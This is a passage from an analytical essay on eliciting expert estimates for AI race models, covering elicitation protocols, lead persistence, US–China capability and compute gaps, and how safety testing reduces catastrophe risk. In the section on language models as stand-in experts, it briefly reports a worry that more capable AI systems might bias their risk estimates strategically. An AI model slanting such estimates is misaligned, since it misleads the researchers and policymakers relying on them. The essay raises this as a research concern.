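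The evidence supports weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions when there are many relevant questions and no single expert gets most of the weight. Organisers should also publish the equal-weight result and tell readers if the race model's conclusion depends on the weighting.

There is less evidence on the accuracy of the protocols. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which discussion made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by developers of IDEA, reports that the protocol has helped groups predict which research findings will replicate. These results are encouraging, but they come from questions whose answers could eventually be checked, and they don't establish that IDEA would estimate the value of winning an AI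 race more accurately than SHELF.

### IDEA in a study of AI risk

The research organisation SaferAI has used IDEA to estimate inputs for models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with one input, the probability that a criminal group succeeds in developing and deploying malware with an AI system's help. Two panels answered the same questions, and Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The choice of panel can evidently change the estimates a great deal, even under the same protocol.

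*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) extends this approach to whole attack scenarios. Its models take as inputs the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage. Experts estimate each input at about five levels of AI capability, each marked by a task from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). At each level, they assume that the AI system solves that task more than nine times in ten but mostly fails at harder ones.

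For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The full set was 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds, covering ten inputs at five capability levels, and each estimate needed a range and a written reason. To reduce the work, the organisers skipped probabilities that were already at least 85 percent without AI. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, led the discussion. Completing one such model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

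The experts disagreed far more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. Organisers of an elicitation for AI race models should expect similarly wide disagreement about the first-mover premium and the persistence of a lead, which have no natural ceiling.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another. One expert's figure was only a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value.

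The confidence intervals in this work represent an expert's uncertainty about the average value of an input, not how much that input varies from one attack to the next. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this approach probably understates the total risk when a few attacks cause extreme damage.

Organisers should ask experts how long the lead in this race could last, rather than how long leads last on average, because an AI race may happen only once. An expert might be almost certain that technological leads last eight months on average, yet think that any particular lead could last from two months to three years. A modeller who used the narrow range for the average would exclude the long leads that make racing most attractive. Organisers should therefore also tell experts to include all their uncertainty about the lead in this race.

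SaferAI's method of combining answers is useful for race models too. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's distributions. This weights all experts equally and keeps each expert's answers together. In a race model, an expert who expects both a long lead and a large premium would supply both numbers in the same run, which preserves some of the correlation between them. To capture correlations within each expert's own uncertainty, which this method misses, the organisers would need to ask a further question, such as what the premium would be if the lead turned out to be short.

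The team also tested a reviewer of its starting estimates, those without AI, by falsifying three of 12 probabilities and warning the reviewer that some might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but race modellers could easily copy the test.

### What is different about race inputs?

Experts can't usefully answer "How likely is a catastrophe?" without knowing what the two racing companies do. The organisers should ask for one probability if both companies spend a year testing, another if only one does and a third if neither does, with everything else held fixed. The differences between these answers show how much the experts think testing helps. Questions about a rival's risk tolerance should also specify what the rival thinks losing would mean, because a government may accept much more risk if it thinks losing means military defeat than if it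 expects to catch up in a year.

The organisers also have to define their terms. Two companies might have equally good public products while one is six months ahead in the systems it uses internally. A definition of "lead" should therefore state which systems count, what test they must pass, who counts as a rival and when the lead ends. A definition of "catastrophe" needs a level of harm, a time limit and a rule for deciding whether AI caused it.

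Small ambiguities in a question can greatly change the experts' answers. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with language models, the briefing gave the share of victims who paid (30 percent) and the amount they paid ($550,000). Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid when a victim pays. Rewording the question fixed the problem. Asking "How much is winning worth?" could lead to the same mistake, since one expert may give the value of a win and another may multiply it by the chance of winning.

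Officials may know a great deal about a government's risk tolerance but be unable to discuss it openly, so it helps to let them answer privately. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, a study of AI and other technologies, used IDEA with 33 participants, including armed forces personnel, and kept their scores anonymous in both rounds. In a field this small, colleagues may still recognise someone from their written reasons, so the facilitator should paraphrase those reasons. Officials still cannot reveal classified information under these protections, but a government could run the same protocol among its own cleared staff and publish only the combined ranges.

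Some experts may also have a motive to slant their answers. Hanea's remedy is to ask only for a model's inputs, so that experts cannot work out its conclusion. This offers little protection with AI race models, because an official who wants more AI funding can guess that describing a rival as reckless will help.

Good calibration questions for race inputs are hard to find. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal question as one whose answer is unknown to everyone at the time but will become known later. Writing these questions also takes expertise. In *Co-designing and building an expert-elicited non-parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of an oyster parasite, two specialists helped write 15 questions and then could not join the panel.

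For the persistence of a lead, organisers could ask experts how long other companies will take to match a newly released AI system on a named test, then wait to see how long they take. For safety effort, AI companies could supply unpublished results from tests of their safeguards. Risk tolerance is much harder, because even good records of a government's past gamble rarely show the highest risk it would have accepted.

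Hanea finds that calibration questions add value whenever researchers check, but she says no theorem proves that they predict how well experts will do on the questions of interest. An expert who predicts product releases well may still have no special insight into a foreign leader.

### Which protocol suits which input?

IDEA with Cooke's scores is a good choice for questions about the persistence of a lead. Experts can use the discussion to agree on what counts as catching up, and organisers can collect suitable calibration questions over several months. Organisers would probably want at least 20 of these questions, and should avoid a score cut-off that gives weight to only one or two experts.

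IDEA also suits the first-mover premium, but with the experts' estimates weighted equally, because there are few relevant calibration questions. Economists and military strategists may mean different things by "value", and a live discussion is more likely to reveal this than a written summary. Actual and perceived value may need separate panels.

SHELF suits narrow questions about safety effort, such as how many dangerous faults a given set of tests would catch, because a small group can examine the same results and may reasonably agree on a distribution. SHELF is less suitable for the probability of catastrophe, where IDEA would preserve the experts' disagreement.

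A written Delphi is probably the best way to ask about a rival's risk tolerance, because current and former officials in different countries can take part without meeting or learning who else is on the panel. The organisers should fix the number of rounds in advance instead of pressing for convergence. They should also weight the answers equally and keep each expert's range.

### Language models as stand-in experts

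Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to test language models in their place. In Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi, one model plays five experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each expert gives an estimate, a range and reasons. The model also plays a mediator, which summarises the answers without saying who gave them. The simulated experts then revise their estimates.

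Lorenz and Fritz first tested the approach on known numbers: the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. These tests used only one round, so they don't measure the benefit of Delphi's feedback. Filling a gap in a table of similar systems is also much easier than estimating how long an unprecedented lead would last.

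The ranges were far less reliable than the best guesses, containing the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The simulated experts were also too alike. On the ransomware questions, two personas played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average before discussion and 0.5 afterwards. The same persona played by two different models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 afterwards. Using several models is therefore a better way to get a wider spread of views than adding personas to one model, which contributes little.

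Comparisons with human experts suggest that simulated experts are also weak on long horizons and open-ended quantities, which are what a race modeller has to ask about. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the models' medians were about 65 millimetres, against 120 for the human panel. For 2300, the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware study, simulated experts were on average within 6 percent of the human estimates for probabilities, but up to 70 percent lower for open-ended quantities.

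*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) has already used such a panel to set the inputs of a game in which an AI company decides whether to give a new system to cyber defenders before attackers can get it. Five personas played by GPT-5.1 estimated how likely each of five AI systems was to complete each of five tasks, such as creating an exploit or testing a patch, within a week. On average, the panel gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 14 percent chance of creating an exploit and Claude Mythos Preview a 26 percent chance.

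Landolt and colleagues then varied these rates according to the spread of the panel's answers and solved the game 150 times for each new release. Giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of runs. But the spread among five personas of one model probably understates the real uncertainty. Landolt and colleagues also varied each rate independently, although a system that is unexpectedly good at one task is likely to be good at others. A fairer test would use several models and vary the rates together.

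Jackson and colleagues report that participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling were divided about stand-in experts. Some worried about the lack of validation, but there was also strong interest in testing the idea, because few people know both AI and the relevant field well. Participants saw skilled forecasters as a partial substitute, but doubted whether their skill would carry over to highly technical questions. Jackson and colleagues also warn that using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI could be circular, and that the answers could favour whatever is common in the training data. More capable systems might bias their estimates strategically. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more than an equally accurate language model.

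Circularity is a particular problem for race models, because the companies that build the leading language models are among the racers. A language model's estimate of its developer's risk tolerance, or of a competitor's, could reflect how that developer trained it. Using language models to pilot the questions is safer. Organisers can run a draft through several of them, read the reasons for any strange answers and fix ambiguous wording before the human experts see the draft.

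## How much is winning worth, and how long does a lead last?

Winning is worth more the longer the lead lasts, so organisers should ask experts to estimate the first-mover premium and the duration of the lead together. Two experts can agree on what a lead is worth per year and still give premiums that differ sevenfold if one expects rivals to catch up in about a year and the other in about ten.

### From a yearly advantage to a premium

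Let v be the yearly advantage, meaning how much better off an actor is in each year that it leads. Let r be the discount rate, and h the yearly rate at which the rival catches up. If h is constant, the chance that the leader is still ahead after t years is e^(−ht), and the lead lasts 1/h years on average. A benefit t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its face value today. The advantage at time t is therefore worth v × e^(−(r + h)t) on average, and adding this up over all future time gives

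value = v/(r + h).

If v = 10, in any unit, and r = 0.05, a lead that lasts one year on average (h = 1) is worth 10/1.05, or 9.5, and one that lasts ten years on average (h = 0.1) is worth 10/0.15, or 66.7. The table gives the value for other discount rates and lead lengths.

| Average lead | r = 0.02 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
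| 10 years | 83.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| 100 years | 333.3 | 166.7 | 90.9 |

The discount rate hardly affects the value of a lead that lasts a year or less, so a panel that expects short leads needn't spend time on it. For a lead of a century, the rate changes the value almost fourfold.

How long a lead lasts can by itself change which game two countries are in. In RAND's one-shot model, the value of a lead is the gap A − B. If a cautious country has a 30 percent chance of beating a rival that accelerates, a country facing a cautious rival does better by accelerating when a fifth of that gap exceeds the shared damage. A fifth of the gap is 1.9 for the one-year lead and 13.3 for the ten-year lead, so if the damage is 5, the countries are in a coordination game in the first case and a prisoner's dilemma in the second.

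The formula assumes a constant rate of catching up, which can hide the largest part of the premium. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 95 percent chance of an ordinary lead, lasting one year on average, and a 5 percent chance of a permanent one. A permanent lead is worth 10/0.05, or 200, so the premium is about 19, twice that of the ordinary lead. More than half of it comes from the 5 percent chance. This expert's median lead would be only about nine months, so a modeller who asked only for the median would miss most of the premium.

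It also assumes that the yearly advantage stays constant. If the advantage grows at a rate g while the lead lasts, the value becomes v/(r + h − g). With h = 1 and g = 0.9, so that the advantage multiplies by about 2.5 every year, the value is again 66.7. A one-year lead with a growing advantage can therefore be worth as much as a ten-year lead with a constant one. If g is at least r + h, the sum has no limit, and the modeller has to ask the experts how large the advantage could become.

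### Whose estimate of the prize?

A government's effort in the race depends on the premium its leaders perceive. A government that expects a ten-year lead but gets a one-year lead will act as if the prize were 66.7 and then receive 9.5.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. Mueller had already argued in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, so a state might attack a rival's AGI project out of fear of a weapon that could never work.

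Washington and Beijing may also value winning differently. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. This is another reason to ask experts about each government separately.

The best evidence that the perceived premium affects decisions comes from RAND exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

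Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with China. The group also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether an AGI lead would last, which suggests that many of them were unsure.

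We can't estimate the premium from these exercises, because Predd and colleagues report only arguments and recommendations. The exercises also don't isolate the premium's effect. Participants who believed in a large premium may have worried less about safety too, and either belief could have led to the aggressive advice.

### Sample questions

A trade-off question can measure the yearly advantage, v. The expert says how much of something familiar the government would give up for a lead of fixed length:

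> Suppose that in 2030 the best AI systems in the United States and China are equally capable. What is the largest share of one year's national income that the US government would give up to be 12 months ahead for that year instead? Answer with what you think officials would decide, even if you think they would be wrong.

An answer of 2 percent means v is 2 percent of national income. Because the question fixes the length of the lead, organisers can combine the answer with a separate estimate of persistence without counting persistence twice. To estimate the actual advantage, they would replace the question's last sentence with one asking for the true benefit.

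Experts who find it artificial to price a lead can answer a reference gamble instead, which compares a certain outcome with a bet:

> Under option 1, a government's rival is certain to reach AGI first, and the government gets the technology later. Under option 2, the government reaches AGI first with probability p, and otherwise never gets the technology. At what value of p would the government find the two options equally good?

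If first place scores 100 and never getting the technology scores 0, an expert's answer of p = 0.7 makes second place worth 70 and the premium 30. A government that dislikes gambling will need a higher p to accept the gamble, which makes the premium look smaller. This is acceptable in a game, where payoffs are meant to reflect attitudes to risk, but misleading if the modeller wants a sum of money. The answer already reflects how long the expert thinks the government expects a lead to last, so multiplying it by persistence would count that duration twice. Organisers should also keep catastrophe out of the gamble, because the question would then measure risk tolerance.

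For persistence, the question needs a milestone that two parties can reach at different times:

> Count from the day a US company first has, in internal use, an AI system that completes at least 80 percent of a named set of month-long AI research projects without human help. How many months will pass before a company based in China has a system that does as well? Give the lowest plausible number, the highest, your best guess, and your confidence that the true number lies between your two bounds. Separately, how likely is it that no company based in China has such a system ten years after that day?

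The last part covers the small chance of a very long lead. Suppose an expert's best guess is eight months and the modeller treats it as a median. A constant rate of catching up would be 0.69 divided by two-thirds of a year, or about 1.04 per year. At that rate, the lead has about a one in 30,000 chance of lasting ten years. If the same expert puts that chance at 5 percent, no constant rate fits both answers, and the modeller should represent the lead as a mixture of a short one and a very long one.

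### What the foreign policy experts said

Nobody appears to have put such a question to a large panel. The nearest substitute is CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of more than 350 experts from around the world, published in July 2026. Respondents placed a slider between 0 and 100 to show how concentrated they expected the ability to build frontier AI, the most advanced AI of the day, to be in 2035. One end meant that two or three actors would have this ability, and the other meant that dozens of states and other groups would. Forty-six percent expected concentration and 54 percent expected diffusion, with only 10 percent giving a score between 40 and 60.

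CFR suggests that the two camps disagree about what will drive progress. If more data and computing power keep producing better systems, frontier AI will stay too expensive for all but a few to build, whereas new algorithms or chips could make it cheap enough for many more to build. CFR also says respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently.

Respondents also said what would change their minds. More than 65 percent said that a major open-source release would spread frontier capabilities. More than 60 percent said that nationalising a frontier lab would concentrate them, and 53 percent said the same of a conflict between the United States and China. A modeller could therefore get quite different answers about how long a lead lasts by specifying in the question whether one of these events occurs.

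The design of the scale may explain some of the split. An expert who expects eight or ten frontier developers has no natural place on it because neither description fits. Slider positions also aren't probabilities. A score of 85 can't mean that a respondent was 85 percent sure, because respondents placed their sliders well away from the middle while rating their own confidence low.

A deeper problem with using the survey to estimate how long a lead lasts is that it counts two exactly level countries as concentration, although neither is ahead. Dozens of developers could also all reach today's frontier in 2035 and still be two years behind a single leader. The survey does show that informed people are split between two incompatible views of the future, so a modeller should run the race model under each before deciding how to pool the two-peaked answers.

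### How far apart are American and Chinese models?

Experts can start from measurements of present gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. American companies built every frontier model on that index from 2023 to late 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American lead was six to nine months.

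With v = 10 and r = 0.05, a lead averaging four months is worth 3.3 and one averaging 14 months is worth 11. If future leads resemble these, persistence is uncertain by a factor of about three, a modest range compared with the one experts might give for v.

Other trackers report the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent.

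Modellers should ask experts to estimate a lead in months rather than as a percentage gap in index scores, because the percentage depends on the index's arbitrary zero point. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) came out. At that rate, a seven-month lead is about 8 points. A leading model in late 2025 scored about 152, so the gap is roughly 5 percent. Adding 100 points to every score would shrink the gap to about 3 percent without changing anything about the models.

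A lead is also hard to measure in months, because companies release models in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, describes three ways to measure the gap. Suppose the leader releases a model scoring 100 on 1 January and one scoring 110 on 1 July, and the follower releases one scoring 105 on 1 December. The gap is 11 months counting from the leader's weaker model and five counting from the stronger one. A smooth line through the leader's releases passes 105 around 1 April, which gives a gap of eight months. scaling01 prefers the smooth line. Whichever method organisers choose, they should state it in the question.

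Estimates of the gap also depend on the test used. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by four months on average. That is half of CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. Gaps vary between skills too. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents in June, according to Bloomberg Intelligence. A month later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. Experts may reasonably start from different gaps depending on whether they think the prize is commercial or military.

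All these figures measure how long a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached, not how long the leader stays in front. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models kept matching earlier American ones within months, yet the United States stayed ahead for about three years. The lag in months is the right input if the prize goes to whoever first reaches a particular milestone, but if it goes to whoever is in front at the time, the modeller needs the time until the leader is overtaken. The record contains no such event, but three years without one rules out little, because even if leaders lost their position at a constant rate of once a year, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none lose it in three years.

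### The gap in computing power

The United States has a much larger lead in the chips that AI runs on. Wang puts total US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. Cottier and Bye (2026) compare single sites in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They estimated the power use of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then used sales records to work out which chips were probably inside. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

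Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity. If Colossus 2's size were known exactly, the 90 percent range would put the ratio between about 8 and 31. That is a wide range for a building that anyone can see in satellite images, so experts should probably not give narrower ranges for a rival's secret projects.

Gaps in computing power may close much more slowly than gaps between models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will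 have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times over the same period, which offsets much of Huawei's gain in memory.

How long a lead lasts depends heavily on policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two American approaches to China's access to chips. If the US lets Chinese firms rent American computing power, its advantage peaks at seven times in 2027 and falls to between three and five times by 2030. If it enforces strict controls, its advantage reaches 12 times in 2027 and is between five and 17 times by 2030, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production. These scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the span from three to 17 times is not the kind of range a race model needs.

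No 2026 panel seems to have forecast the gap between models in months, but individuals and small groups made earlier forecasts. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power. Chinese models did not catch up on Epoch AI's index. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast a Chinese lag of three to six months despite a fivefold American advantage in computing power. The reasoning was that American chips are scattered among many companies, while China could concentrate its own in one national project. CAISI's eight-month figure is above that range, but it concerns a single model, whereas the forecast concerned a future national effort.

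### The case for a lasting advantage

People who expect a lasting advantage usually base their case on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Better systems speed up research, which produces still better systems. Full self-improvement, with no human involvement, is not yet possible, but Rhodium Group thinks it may be getting close.

Computing power strengthens the argument. If two countries have equally good AI researchers, the one with seven times as many chips can run about seven times as many of them, or let each one run far more experiments. The leader keeps this advantage even if its ideas leak, because a rival that steals the best model still has to run it on its own chips.

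Anthropic, a leading American lab, argues that democracies must hold the lead and that their main task is to avoid wasting the advantage they already have. It warns of a future in which authoritarian governments set the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and its allies as believing that the United States has only months to use its advantage in chips. On this view, v is enormous and may grow, and h falls towards zero if the leader uses its advantage in time. Anthropic would benefit commercially from controls on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine its case carefully but doesn't refute it.

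### The case for short leads

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI knowledge leaks too easily for anyone to stay far ahead. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the methods largely secret. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also train their own systems on a leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Rivals could learn more by spying than they do through distillation.

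Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. They argue that those leads rest on factories, capital and practical know-how, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm. This explains well why models spread quickly, but it also supports the case for a lasting AI lead, because frontier AI runs on chips made with those lithography machines. Arbel and Tokson themselves think that a sustainable lead would come from chips, data centres and energy.

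They also doubt that self-improvement would make a lead permanent. Returns to research usually diminish, and hardware and electricity would eventually limit growth, so a rival that entered the same cycle later would catch up. The former Nvidia chief Jensen Huang, whose company profited from selling chips to China, agrees. Rhodium Group reports that he regards self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development.

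Even a large technical lead might be worth less than it seems. CNAS argues that a country with AGI might fail to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems offline. If Fearon is right, the leading country could become much richer than a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to invade it safely or force it to stop its AI programme. The earlier example would then need a chance of a permanent lead below 5 percent, or a lower value for that lead.

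### Can past gaps predict a lead held by self-improving AI?

Suppose the leader's research becomes five times as fast on the day its AI reaches a certain level, and a rival seven months behind gets the same boost when it reaches that level. The rival will still reach every later milestone seven months after the leader, so measuring only the lag would show no change. But at five times the current pace, seven months of progress equals about 41 points on Epoch AI's index instead of 8, or almost three years of progress at the old speed.

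If progress then hits a limit, the rival reaches it seven months later and the gap closes, as Arbel and Tokson expect. If the rival never gets the boost, perhaps because it lacks the chips, it will be about 64 points behind after one year, which is four and a half years of work at its old pace. The measured lag of seven months could lead to either outcome, so past gaps are useful evidence about h, as long as the follower can take the same path, but poor evidence about v.

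A faster frontier does not automatically mean a longer lag. In the one modest test so far, the arrival of reasoning models raised the frontier's pace to 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, and DeepSeek still followed within four months. However, human researchers made that advance and other human researchers could copy it. The speedup was also only a little over twofold, far less than believers in full self-improvement have in mind.

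The measurements also cover only models that companies have released or let others test. Leading labs keep stronger models for internal use, so the true lead may be longer than seven or eight months. A company whose AI is improving itself would have good reason to keep the newest version private, and rivals could then no longer train on its outputs. Organisers can find out how much experts think this matters by asking the persistence question twice, once assuming the leader sells access to its newest system and once assuming it does not.

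## How much does safety effort reduce the risk?

A company that has never tested its AI system may learn a lot from the first month of tests and very little from the twelfth. A race model therefore needs a curve for this input, giving the probability of catastrophe at each level of safety effort. A simple one is

p(s) = p₀ × e^(−ks),

where s is the number of units of effort added to today's level, p₀ is the probability of catastrophe if the developer adds none, and k measures how much each unit helps. If one unit cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent, k is ln(20/10), or 0.69. If it cuts the risk only to 18 percent, k is 0.11.

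The value of k affects how much effort a developer will choose. Suppose a developer accepts the delay from a unit of effort only if that unit cuts the risk by at least four percentage points. With k = 0.69, the first three units cut the risk by 10, 5 and 2.5 points, so the developer adds two units. With k = 0.11, the first unit cuts it by only 2 points, so the developer adds none.

Race models make different assumptions about how risk falls with safety effort. Armstrong and colleagues assume a linear relationship, in which each unit of precaution reduces risk by the same amount and full precaution eliminates it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no danger until capability passes a threshold that rises at the safety speed, g.

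### What counts as one unit of effort?

If organisers ask what "twice as much safety effort" would achieve, one expert may picture twice as many researchers, another twice as much computing power, and a third a delay twice as long. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) instead measures effort by the number of data points a company collects for safety training. Answers in different units can't be compared, because there is no fixed rate for converting between them.

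*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much the unit used to measure safety effort matters. Its model, like Gan's race model, assumes that full-speed development takes 18 months, carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and leaves safety research 5 percent of the company's computing power. It also assumes that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only 21 percent. Devoting all computing power to safety multiplies the share by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.7.

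A month of delay is also poorly defined, because its value depends on what the company does during it. Suppose the company pauses for 12 months at the start and then develops AI at its old pace. Gan's formulas imply a final risk of about 57 percent if all computing power serves customers during the pause, 40 percent if safety research continues at its usual rate, and 15 percent if safety research also gets the computing power that the pause frees. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a pause by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models. Compliance may be easy to check, but this kind of pause leaves the highest risk of the three in Gan's model.

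A share of computing power also needs a date for the total it is measured against. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to align superintelligent AI. If a company's computing power quadruples in a year, 20 percent of the original amount is 5 percent of the new total.

Organisers should therefore define a unit as a complete recipe, including the staff, the computing power, the time and where these come from.

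### Three levels and a curve

Murray and colleagues asked experts for the inputs of their cyberattack models at several fixed levels of AI capability, because they found the link between capability and risk too complex for a direct formula. The same approach works for safety effort:

> A US company has an AI system that can do the work of its own research staff. Before release, it can add 0, 3 or 6 months of testing, using 200 people and 10 percent of its computing power. In each case, what is the probability that the system causes more than a million deaths within five years of its release? Assume that the company's rivals follow the same plans in all three cases.

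Here, one unit of effort is three months of this testing. The table shows answers from three imaginary experts and the value of k that best fits each set, using least squares on the logarithms of the answers.

| Expert | No added testing | 3 months | 6 months | Fitted k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.69 |
| Second | 20% | 10% | 9% | 0.40 |
| Third | 20% | 18% | 9% | 0.40 |

The second and third experts get the same k, although one thinks the first three months provide nearly all the benefit and the other thinks they provide very little. When the levels are evenly spaced, the middle answer has no effect on the fitted k. A modeller who looked only at k would miss the disagreement, so the answers are worth plotting first.

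The formula assumes that every unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, and that enough effort can bring the risk as close to zero as anyone likes. Only the first expert's answers fit this. The second expert's fit a curve with a floor, f, below which no amount of testing can push the risk:

p(s) = f + (p₀ − f) × e^(−ks).

For this expert, f is 8.9 percent and k is 2.3. After nine months of testing, the curve with a floor gives a risk of 8.9 percent, and the simple curve gives 5.5 percent. But a curve with three unknowns can fit these three answers exactly, so organisers would need a fourth level to test it.

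The third expert may believe in a threshold. *Against racing to AGI* describes one: a developer can deploy AI safely only if its "safety range", the highest capability it can handle safely, is above the capability it has reached. Effort that leaves the safety range too low does not reduce the risk. An expert who believes this but is unsure where the threshold is can still give smooth answers. If they think it is equally likely to be at one, two, three or four units of effort, their estimate of the risk falls in four equal steps. Organisers who want to know about thresholds therefore have to ask about them directly.

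Modellers also have to choose whether to apply the formula to the probability of catastrophe or, as Gan does, to the cumulative hazard. The choice matters little at low risks but more at high ones. Halving the hazard reduces a 20 percent risk to 10.6 percent, close to the 10 percent that results from halving the probability. It reduces a 75 percent risk to 50 percent, whereas halving the probability reduces it to 37.5 percent.

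To get a range for k, it is better to ask experts directly what fraction of the original risk would remain after one unit of added testing. An answer of 40 to 70 percent puts k between 0.36 and 0.92. Deriving k from separate estimates of the risk with and without testing can give a much wider range. For example, an expert might put the risk at 5 to 40 percent without added testing and at 2 to 20 percent with one unit. Combining the extremes puts k anywhere from −1.4 to 3.0, and the lowest value would mean that testing quadruples the risk. Yet the same expert may be quite sure that testing roughly halves the risk, whatever the initial risk is.

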